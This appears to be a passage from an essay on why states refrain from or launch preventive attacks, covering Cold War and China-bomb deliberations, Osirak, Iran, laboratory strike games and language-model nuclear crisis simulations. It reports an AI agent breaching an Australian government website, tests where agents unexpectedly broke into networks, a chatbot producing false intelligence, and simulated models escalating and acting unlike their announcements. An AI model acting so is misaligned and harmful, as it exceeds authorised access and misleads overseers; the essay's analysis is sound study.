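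Even when only the United States had atomic bombs, its gains from attacking the Soviet Union were uncertain. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. The United States itself was therefore fairly safe, but the Soviet army could have retaliated against an American attack by overrunning much of western Europe.

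Truman's advisers considered preventive war in 1950 and rejected it, partly because they doubted that bombing would make Moscow surrender and partly because they thought most Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Historians generally agree that Eisenhower rejected it too, and his administration's policy at the end of 1954 ruled it out explicitly.

These reasons fit more than one explanation of restraint. Moral repugnance belongs to the preference case, since it would apply even if the Soviet Union could not hit back, while fear for western Europe belongs to the threat case. Some officials' own estimates favoured attacking before the lead disappeared, and presidents overruled them. That resembles the estimate case only if the officials' forecast counts as the government's, because a president who disagreed with it was acting on a different estimate.

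### China's first bomb

The best-documented decision not to attack is the United States' decision not to destroy China's nuclear programme. In the early 1960s, the United States was vastly stronger than China, which had no nuclear weapons and whose alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to trace how two American administrations considered destroying the programme and decided against it.

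President Kennedy expected to gain a great deal by stopping China from building a nuclear bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". A 1961 State Department report expected the damage to be more political than military, because Asian governments might conclude that China was the rising power and loosen their ties with Washington. But in Kennedy's first two years, nobody in the government produced a full analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change.

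William Foster, the head of the government's arms control agency, said Kennedy mused aloud about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting in his diary for 21 June 1963. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that the government's published history left out a passage in that entry about an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Kennedy's musing fits the threat case well because he was drawn to an attack that China could not trace, which suggests that the likely response to an open one held him back.

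Kennedy also wanted Soviet help. One Pentagon paper proposed joint steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with American and Soviet air strikes on a few Chinese sites. Kennedy even considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear force, which Moscow opposed because it would have given West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

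Kennedy turned to Taiwan next. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed sending commandos against the Chinese sites and asked for American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could get as far as Baotou, and whether China would shoot down their planes. He did not want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, which he thought had been based more on hope than on realistic assessment. The two governments agreed to study the idea. In December, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack as well.

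### An estimate against attacking

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, changed the debate by asking how much a Chinese bomb would matter. In a study of October 1963, he concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States, so its leaders would have strong reason to remain cautious. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this asymmetry and that "present policies require no change". Robert Komer, an official on the National Security Council staff, saw at once that there was less reason to attack China if it was going to be cautious.

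In April 1964, Robert Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. It examined four methods.

| Method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Open American air attack without nuclear weapons | Complete destruction would take too many flights |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the forces, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | The United States had no suitable agents |
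| A 100-man sabotage team dropped from Taiwanese aircraft | It could do great damage but not destroy a whole facility |

A successful attack on China's nuclear sites would have removed India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and Japan might have decided against building one too. But American intelligence might have missed some of the sites, and China could have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Even if the attack succeeded, Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild within four or five years, probably underground and with better air defences.

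Delaying a rival's weapons programme is worth much less than ending it permanently. Suppose a nuclear-armed China would do the United States 2 units of harm a year and a war would do 100. A five-year delay would then prevent 10 units of harm, so an attack certain to achieve it is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 10%. An attack that stopped the programme for thirty years would prevent 60 units, which would justify a risk of war of up to 60%.

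McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that State Department planners underestimated the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, he wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. But Burr and Richelson say it isn't clear whether he supported action or only more analysis.

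On 15 September 1964, Bundy met the secretaries of state and defence and the director of the CIA. They decided to let China conduct its test rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if fighting broke out with China, and they still hoped to act with Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower, which in Burr and Richelson's view effectively settled the argument. Johnson was also campaigning as the candidate of peace in the approaching election and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and both probably influenced the decision.

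China tested its bomb on 16 October. In late August, CIA analysts had judged that the test would not come before the end of the year. They believed the bomb would use plutonium, and that the reactor they thought was at Baotou could not yet have made enough. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. A plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had described as behind schedule, had produced suitable uranium by January. A sabotage team might have destroyed the facility at Baotou and left Lanzhou running.

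This mistake supports the advice to discount attractive plans of attack, but the episode is not an example of the estimate case. Kennedy was tempted before anyone had made a careful estimate, and he seems to have requested better intelligence to keep the option open. By the time President Johnson decided, the most thorough analysis was against an attack. The exceptions agreed in September are also evidence against the preference case, because an administration that preferred a nuclear-armed China to a successful strike would not have kept looking for a partner.

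### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, Moscow considered the same attack. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a disputed island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, although Khrushchev and Robert Johnson had predicted caution. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. American officials let it be known that such a war would deeply concern them. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart in September, border talks began in October, and no attack followed.

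The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons, but China had already tested a hydrogen bomb and could have drawn Soviet forces into a long war on its territory. China was also becoming stronger, so attacking later would be more dangerous. It is still uncertain whether Soviet leaders came close to attacking and then decided against it, or whether the diplomat's question was part of a campaign to frighten China into negotiating. If it was part of such a campaign, Moscow got much of what it wanted without attacking, and the episode shows successful pressure more than restraint.

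### Two attacks

Israel did attack when it saw a similar danger. On 7 June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to build a nuclear bomb and that Israel might not survive one. He also thought the opportunity would soon disappear, since bombing the reactor after it began operating could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in a poor position to retaliate, and it did not strike back at the time. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack.

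Unlike American planners in 1964, Begin had one vulnerable target, a weak and distracted opponent, and an air force that could destroy the target in one raid. He also expected much more harm from waiting than they did. Yet Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one.

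Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear facilities, including one deep under a mountain. Both governments said they were preventing an Iranian bomb. Iran's regional allies had been badly weakened and Israel had already damaged its air defences, so retaliation looked more bearable than it had a few years earlier. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and then, after giving warning, a smaller salvo at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire began on 24 June. American estimates of how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years.

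By the spring of 2026, the United States was at war with Iran over its vow to keep Tehran from getting nuclear weapons, as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts. Retaliation in 2025 had been limited, but an attacker that gains only a short delay may have to fight again, and it should include the losses from that later fighting in its first estimate.

These cases show that fear of future weakness can lead a state to attack when it thinks it can bear the response. Neither target had nuclear weapons, so the cases can't show whether a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects.

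### Why peace is hard to explain

A handful of cases can't show which conditions usually lead to an attack, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, built a dataset of attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 and of attacks that governments seriously considered. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country's programme if they had previously fought that country, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy interests were very different from their own. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences when a particular country's bomb seems threatening enough. American policy towards China partly fits these findings, since the two countries had fought in Korea and Mao's government was highly autocratic. But those factors better explain why Washington considered an attack than why it decided against one.

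Counting attacks that governments only considered reduces a serious problem, which is that deterrence affects which disputes become crises at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 governments face likely retaliation and 200 face only doubtful retaliation.

| Threat of retaliation | Governments | Crises | Attacks | Attacks per crisis | Attacks per government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 800 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 1% |
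| Doubtful | 200 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 10% |

Likely retaliation makes attacks ten times rarer, but a researcher who studied only the crises would conclude that it makes them more common. Most governments that face likely retaliation never start a crisis, and the few that do are unusually determined. Political scientists call this a selection effect, because the threat of retaliation has already influenced which cases enter the sample.

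Stephen Quackenbush tested perfect deterrence theory, which holds that a threat must be both believable and painful enough to deter. He examined pairs of states that had some opportunity to fight, including years in which nothing happened, and found that their behaviour generally matched the theory's predictions. His results are useful evidence that threats and preferences matter together. But he had to estimate each side's preferences from outward signs such as its alliances and military strength, which can't show what a particular leader believed.

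Counting the attacks that states considered does not solve the problem either, because researchers can count only those they know about. The historian Gordon Chang first made the American discussions about China public in 1988, a quarter of a century after they took place. Bundy, who had taken part, dismissed them that year as talk without serious planning. Foster's account of Kennedy's remarks stayed classified until 1994. A dataset compiled in 1985 would probably have shown that nobody considered attacking during that period.

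A long peace is also weak evidence of why a state held back. Suppose an observer at first thinks the preference, threat and estimate cases equally likely. A state in the preference case never attacks, one in the threat case has a 2% chance of attacking each year, and one in the estimate case has a 5% chance. After twenty peaceful years, the observer should put the probabilities at 49%, 33% and 18%. The threat case is almost as likely as it was at the start. A single document showing what leaders feared could be better evidence than the twenty years of peace.

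### A false alarm at sea

The first reported near-attack attributed to a military's use of generative AI came during the war with Iran. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American armed forces claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

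An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second step may have done as much harm as the first, because officers are used to relying on reports in this format and the chatbot's guess looked like finished intelligence.

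CNN relied on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war, but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding party. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond the known facts. His point that the model misled people who were directly supervising it is better supported.

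Human analysts were just as wrong about Baotou in 1964, but several agencies spent years arguing about what to do. The American military now wants AI to help it decide faster. If it began acting on twenty false reports a year, and a late check had a 95% chance of catching each one, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one mistaken operation each year. Experts quoted by Hindustan Times say the government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

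An outsider could also have easily misread the restraint in this incident. A Chinese observer who saw American aircraft approach the ship and turn back might have concluded that the Americans were afraid of China, although by CNN's account the operation stopped because someone checked the evidence.

### An intrusion nobody ordered

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had breached a government website in June. The news broke on the second day of President Xi's visit to Washington. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. In *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times commentary, Cory Alpert warns that AI systems could now commit hostile acts without any political decision.

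Schelling's model of surprise attack gives each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't. A stray AI agent could plausibly cause such a mistake today. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. But a Chinese laboratory that found an American agent in its network might reasonably suspect sabotage, especially if both governments had adopted MAIM, in which sabotage is the expected response to a bid for dominance.

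Suppose China thinks there is a 2% chance each year that Washington will order an intrusion and a 6% chance that a stray American AI agent will cause one. If China finds an intrusion, the chance that Washington ordered it is only about 25%. Without stray agents, it would be close to 100%. This uncertainty is a reason not to retaliate at once, but it also gives a government that did order an attack an excuse. Accidents could therefore weaken deterrence of deliberate sabotage even if they never start a war.

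### Talking to the rival

The United States and China have begun to discuss such dangers. After a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, China said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm it, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. After Xi's visit in September, Washington announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American name for the talks refers to "super intelligence", and the Chinese name only to AI. The next exchange is due by November.

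An incident channel would probably help more with a stray agent than with a suspicious ship. If Washington had asked about the cargo, Beijing would have denied that it was nuclear either way, so the denial would have revealed little. After an intrusion, the company responsible could hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, which the victim could compare with its own records. Faking the company's records would be harder than issuing a false denial, although a government might still refuse to release them.

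The channel gives each side less assurance that the other won't exploit its restraint. CBS News quotes Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's government sees calls to slow AI development as an American attempt to secure technological dominance. Dario Amodei gave China's government some reason to think so when he argued that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible to pace development safely. President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins. An offer to slow down is not very reassuring if the country making it also intends to stay ahead.

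Some useful measures require little trust. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests sharing good practice in cybersecurity and cooperating to keep terrorists from misusing AI. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own AI for the sake of its own security, regardless of what the other does. That would treat safety as a harmony game, in which caution is the best choice whatever the rival chooses. Sheehan's proposal could make accidents like the one in Australia less common, but it would let both countries keep advancing the technology, so each would still have to worry about the other reaching ASI first.

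## Experiments with people and simulations with language models

Experimenters can change one condition at a time and count who attacks. Historians can't do this with 1964, for example by making China better armed, to find out what kept the United States from attacking. But the players in these experiments are students risking a few dollars or language models acting as national leaders. In this section, defection means striking first, either by disabling another player in the student games or by using nuclear weapons in the simulated crises.

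### Striking with nothing to gain

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave two anonymous players 1,500 yen and a button each. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other button. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept all their money. Nearly half the players pressed.

Pressing couldn't make anyone richer, but a spiteful player might pay 100 yen to make a stranger 1,000 yen poorer. To separate spite from fear, the experimenters ran another version in which only one of the two players could press. One of 26 players did. With so few players, the true rate could be as high as 20%, still far below half.

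The one-button version is a small-scale example of the preference case, since the player could attack without any risk of retaliation and almost always preferred not to. Giving the other player a button did not change these preferences, but it meant that the first player could also be attacked.

In her thesis on these experiments, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic argues that a threat alone can make people attack in self-defence, even when it is unreasonable to expect the other player to attack. The payoffs suggest that the fear was more reasonable than that, because they form an assurance game. Against a player who presses, pressing earns 950 yen on average, since each player has an even chance of being first, and waiting earns 500. Against a player who waits, pressing earns 1,400 yen and waiting 1,500. Pressing therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the other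 player presses exceeds the critical risk of 100/(100 + 450), or about 18%. Nearly half the players pressed, so a player could expect about 1,000 yen from waiting and about 1,175 from pressing.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a repeat of the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each started with 1,000 yen, about $9, and the victim lost only 500. The smaller loss raises the critical risk to 33%, and only 19% pressed. This time pressing out of fear was a mistake, because waiting was worth about 904 yen on average and pressing about 861.

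The table compares the versions in which both players had a button. Its last column shows how often two players picked at random would both have held back.

| Version | Victim's loss | Critical risk | Players who pressed | Pairs in which neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, strangers | 1,000 yen | 18% | Nearly 50% | About 25% |
| 2013, players sorted into groups | 1,000 yen | 18% | 29–32% | About 50% |
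| 2017, players sorted into groups | 500 yen | 33% | 19% | 65% |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, and they fit the theory that people attack less when they have less to fear from being attacked first. But the two experiments used different students, and the later one gave its students less money and less time, so the smaller loss may not explain the whole difference.

In the 2017 experiment, students were sorted by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Exactly the same share attacked members of the other group as attacked members of their own, though the experimenters had expected players to treat their own group better. A label alone did not make people more aggressive, but that is little evidence about the United States and China, which have a long history and real interests at stake.

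Differences between individuals were much larger. In 2017, 30 of 100 men pressed the button, compared with 4 of 76 women. An average across students is therefore a poor guide to what a particular leader would do, especially since leaders reach office partly because of their temperament.

The small sums are less of a problem than they might seem, because the critical risk would be the same if every payoff were a million times larger, though people might treat that risk differently. A bigger difference from decisions by states is that almost everyone who pressed in the 2013 experiment did so within the first second, without advisers, a hotline or any chance to learn what the other player intended. The results therefore apply more to a sudden nuclear alarm than to a race to superintelligence that lasts for years.

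### When the victim can hit back

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer contest in which two players built up earnings over many rounds and either could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost everything earned so far, received much less in later rounds and could no longer strike. They used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no sign of pure spite, but fear led as many as 80% of players to strike in some conditions. Other pairs developed enough trust to stay at peace.

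In both of these games, the first strike rules out retaliation. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, made retaliation possible by letting players buy weapons. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could spend AU$1 on a "token", which the researchers thought of as a rocket. Striking cost AU$1.50. A player with more rockets could disable the other safely, a player with fewer disabled only himself, and if both had the same number, both lost.

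The students bought rockets and attacked, even though a strike brought no direct profit. Two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would have bought no rockets and never attacked.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Each sees only its own | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
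| One starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and both can trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

The first version shows how much guaranteed retaliation mattered. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither got ahead and neither struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the lead appeared. Since the players chose how many rockets to buy, the pairs that stayed level may have differed in other ways too. The third version avoids this problem because the experimenters chose who started ahead. Strikes were more common than in the first version, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

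Hiding the rockets had the largest effect. In the second version, one player was ahead at some point in 16 of the pairs, but none of those leads resulted in a strike, because nobody knew about them.

The retaliation threshold helps explain this caution. Suppose a player has earned AU$15 halfway through the game, expects another AU$15, and would otherwise buy six more rockets. Staying at peace is worth AU$24. A successful strike would make the rockets unnecessary and leave AU$28.50. A strike that backfired would leave nothing, since the AU$1.50 still to be earned would only cover the cost of striking. The player should therefore hold back if there is more than a 16% chance that the other has at least as many rockets, but that chance is zero for a player who can see that they have more.

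This result is evidence against the view that openness always makes rivals safer. In the game, secrecy protected the weaker player because the stronger one couldn't be sure of being stronger. AI that revealed where a rival kept its nuclear weapons could remove this kind of protection. But secrecy in the game was total and applied equally to both sides, whereas a real state might see just enough of a secret AI project to be frightened by it. Players also knew that a rival could buy at most one rocket per round, but no such limit applies to a breakthrough in algorithms.

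Abbink and colleagues also noticed that unequal pairs usually stayed at peace when the gap was large. Of the nine peaceful pairs in the third version, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. Nine of those 15 came in the first round, when no other gap was possible, which weakens the apparent support for the view that a near-tie is the most dangerous position in an arms race.

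In the fourth version, the two players could share AU$7 each round if they agreed on how to divide it. They nearly always split it evenly, and strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%. A player who struck would have lost the income from future trade, so the drop fits the theory that a state is easier to deter when peace is worth more to it. But trading also gave the players a chance to cooperate every round, which may have built trust, and the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to the money and how much to trust.

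Fear seems to explain most of the behaviour in these games. When Abbink and colleagues asked players in the first two versions why they had bought rockets, 82% of the buyers said it was for protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. Three players struck in the final round, when an attack could no longer protect them, so there was probably some spite as well.

None of these experiments offers a prize for attacking. A government that expected ASI to let it dominate the world would have a reason to strike that the students lacked. The experiments therefore show only how often people attack when there is no prize, and can't show how often they would resist one.

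### Language models as nuclear powers

Simulations with language models do include territory and victory as prizes. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged longer crises between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all.

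The models led two invented states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a fairly small army. The other had 347 warheads and nearly nine times as many divisions. Each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

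Both sides moved at the same time, and whichever escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference. A side won immediately if its territorial lead became large enough. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and the other side wasn't told that the extra escalation was an accident.

The table gives each model's wins against other models and the share of its games, including those against itself, in which it reached each level.

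| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat still counted as crossing the threshold for use. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 carried out two, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that a simulated accident escalated.

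No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action they took was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did about 7% of the time.

### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

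GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. If the deadline made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Its wins also rose, from none of four to six of eight, but this is weaker evidence that the deadline mattered, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.

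In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won the game. GPT-5.2's long record of restraint had made the sudden escalation harder to predict.

A state that expected its rival to build ASI within months might also feel that it was running out of time. The simulation gives some reason to worry about that, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline. As Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, the instructions told the model that the side which struck first would probably survive and dominate, while the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. In another, losing meant that the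 leader would face prison or execution. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these threats as much as to the deadline. Running the same story with and without a deadline would help separate the two effects.

The deadline also lets a model launch nuclear weapons on the last turn of a game to avoid defeat without facing the consequences that a government would face afterward.

### Threats that seldom worked

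Payne checked what the other side did after each of 268 nuclear-level actions, including both threats and strikes. It de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after only 18% of those at the level of a tactical strike or higher. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the models.

These figures are better evidence about compelling a rival than about deterring it. They come from crises that had already begun, and they leave out any attack that a model decided against because it feared the response. They also don't show how often the other side would have de-escalated if nobody had threatened it.

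The models' reputations seem to have mattered more than their arsenals. GPT-5.2 became known for doing what it announced, but when there was no deadline it usually announced restraint, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, but once the conflict reached nuclear levels, it went further than announced in more than half its moves, and its opponents failed to adjust.

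Payne also argues that strong credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the crisis turned nuclear by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, but that game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. It is impossible to say how much credibility contributed to either result, because there was only one such game per model and each had a different story.

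### Restraint against a model's own interest

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept losing territory and still refused to escalate. In one game it wrote, "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available." Payne suggests that this restraint, which superficially resembles the estimate case, came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters tend to like diplomatic language, so the model may have learned to avoid escalation even when escalating would help it win. He notes that outsiders can't confirm this without access to the training.

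Payne's measurements show that the model underestimated its opponents' escalation by an average of 43 points, on a scale where a tactical nuclear strike scores 450. In places, though, he says it accurately predicted their aggression and chose restraint anyway. If it expected its opponents to hold back, its restraint may have been an ordinary misjudgement, so these games are not a clear example of the estimate case.

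The restraint seems to be partly a trait of the model. In an earlier tournament based on the prisoner's dilemma, Payne and a colleague found that OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when the results were disastrous for them, while Google's models exploited cooperative opponents. The later study found similar behavior in newer versions, which suggests that the tendency persisted through at least one update.

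### How the rules and wording shape the result

The scoring rewarded escalation. A model lost territory if it de-escalated and its opponent did not, and the models could see the territorial balance as they played. An all-out nuclear attack destroyed both sides only if both launched in the same turn. If one side attacked alone and gained enough territory, it won before the other could retaliate. The rules left out the second strike, so they may have turned what would be an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

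The victory conditions also did not count civilian deaths, so a model that treated the crisis as a game to win would have had little reason to consider them. Payne found that Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear weapons as tools. GPT-5.2 took more care to avoid population centres. All three models played under the same rules, so the rules can't explain this difference.

Some of the models' reasoning came directly from their instructions. Payne takes their talk of seizing an opportunity before it disappears as support for the theory that shifts in power make states more aggressive. But Claude wrote in one such game that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Gemini described its own unpredictability as a strategic asset after its instructions had described the leader it was playing as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever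 state it led. That is a good reason to think the models differ, but it doesn't make their reasoning independent evidence for the theory.

Language models have also been trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy. When a model generates an explanation of why it must protect its credibility, it may be reproducing arguments that Schelling and others made about such crises. The students in the laboratory had no such arguments to reproduce, and their instructions avoided words like "attack" and "opponent". Their behaviour is therefore better evidence that fear alone can cause a strike, even though their game was much less like a nuclear crisis.

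### Comparing models with people

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues compared the two more directly in 2024 by giving language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, reacted strongly to small changes in the scenario, and didn't respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. Those models are now several generations old, and the experts were also playing a game in which nobody had to give a real order.

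*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the recent work at King's College London, where Payne is based, for using abstract scenarios that reveal little about real escalation. Keay built more detailed ones, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran them hundreds of times. He gave the model military doctrine and historical cases to read and made it weigh escalation against restraint before each decision. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake. Their use was mostly limited, and the usual result was a stalemate or a pause for bargaining.

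Keay says that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. But he had also used lessons from such exercises to build the simulations, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The commentary doesn't say how often nuclear weapons were used, so his results can't be compared directly with Payne's. They suggest, though, that the scenario and the instructions affect how far a model escalates.

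Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. This supports the theoretical case for automated retaliation, but the experiments measured how people judged a hypothetical threat, and a government facing a real one would have much more to consider.

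A language model's choices matter more directly if a government uses the model for advice. Payne points out that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, though nobody proposes giving language models control of nuclear weapons. An officer who asked a model for options might describe a crisis as a last chance, or mention a deadline, without realising how much this could change the answer. The officer could easily check by asking the same question several times, with the deadline removed or the two sides reversed.
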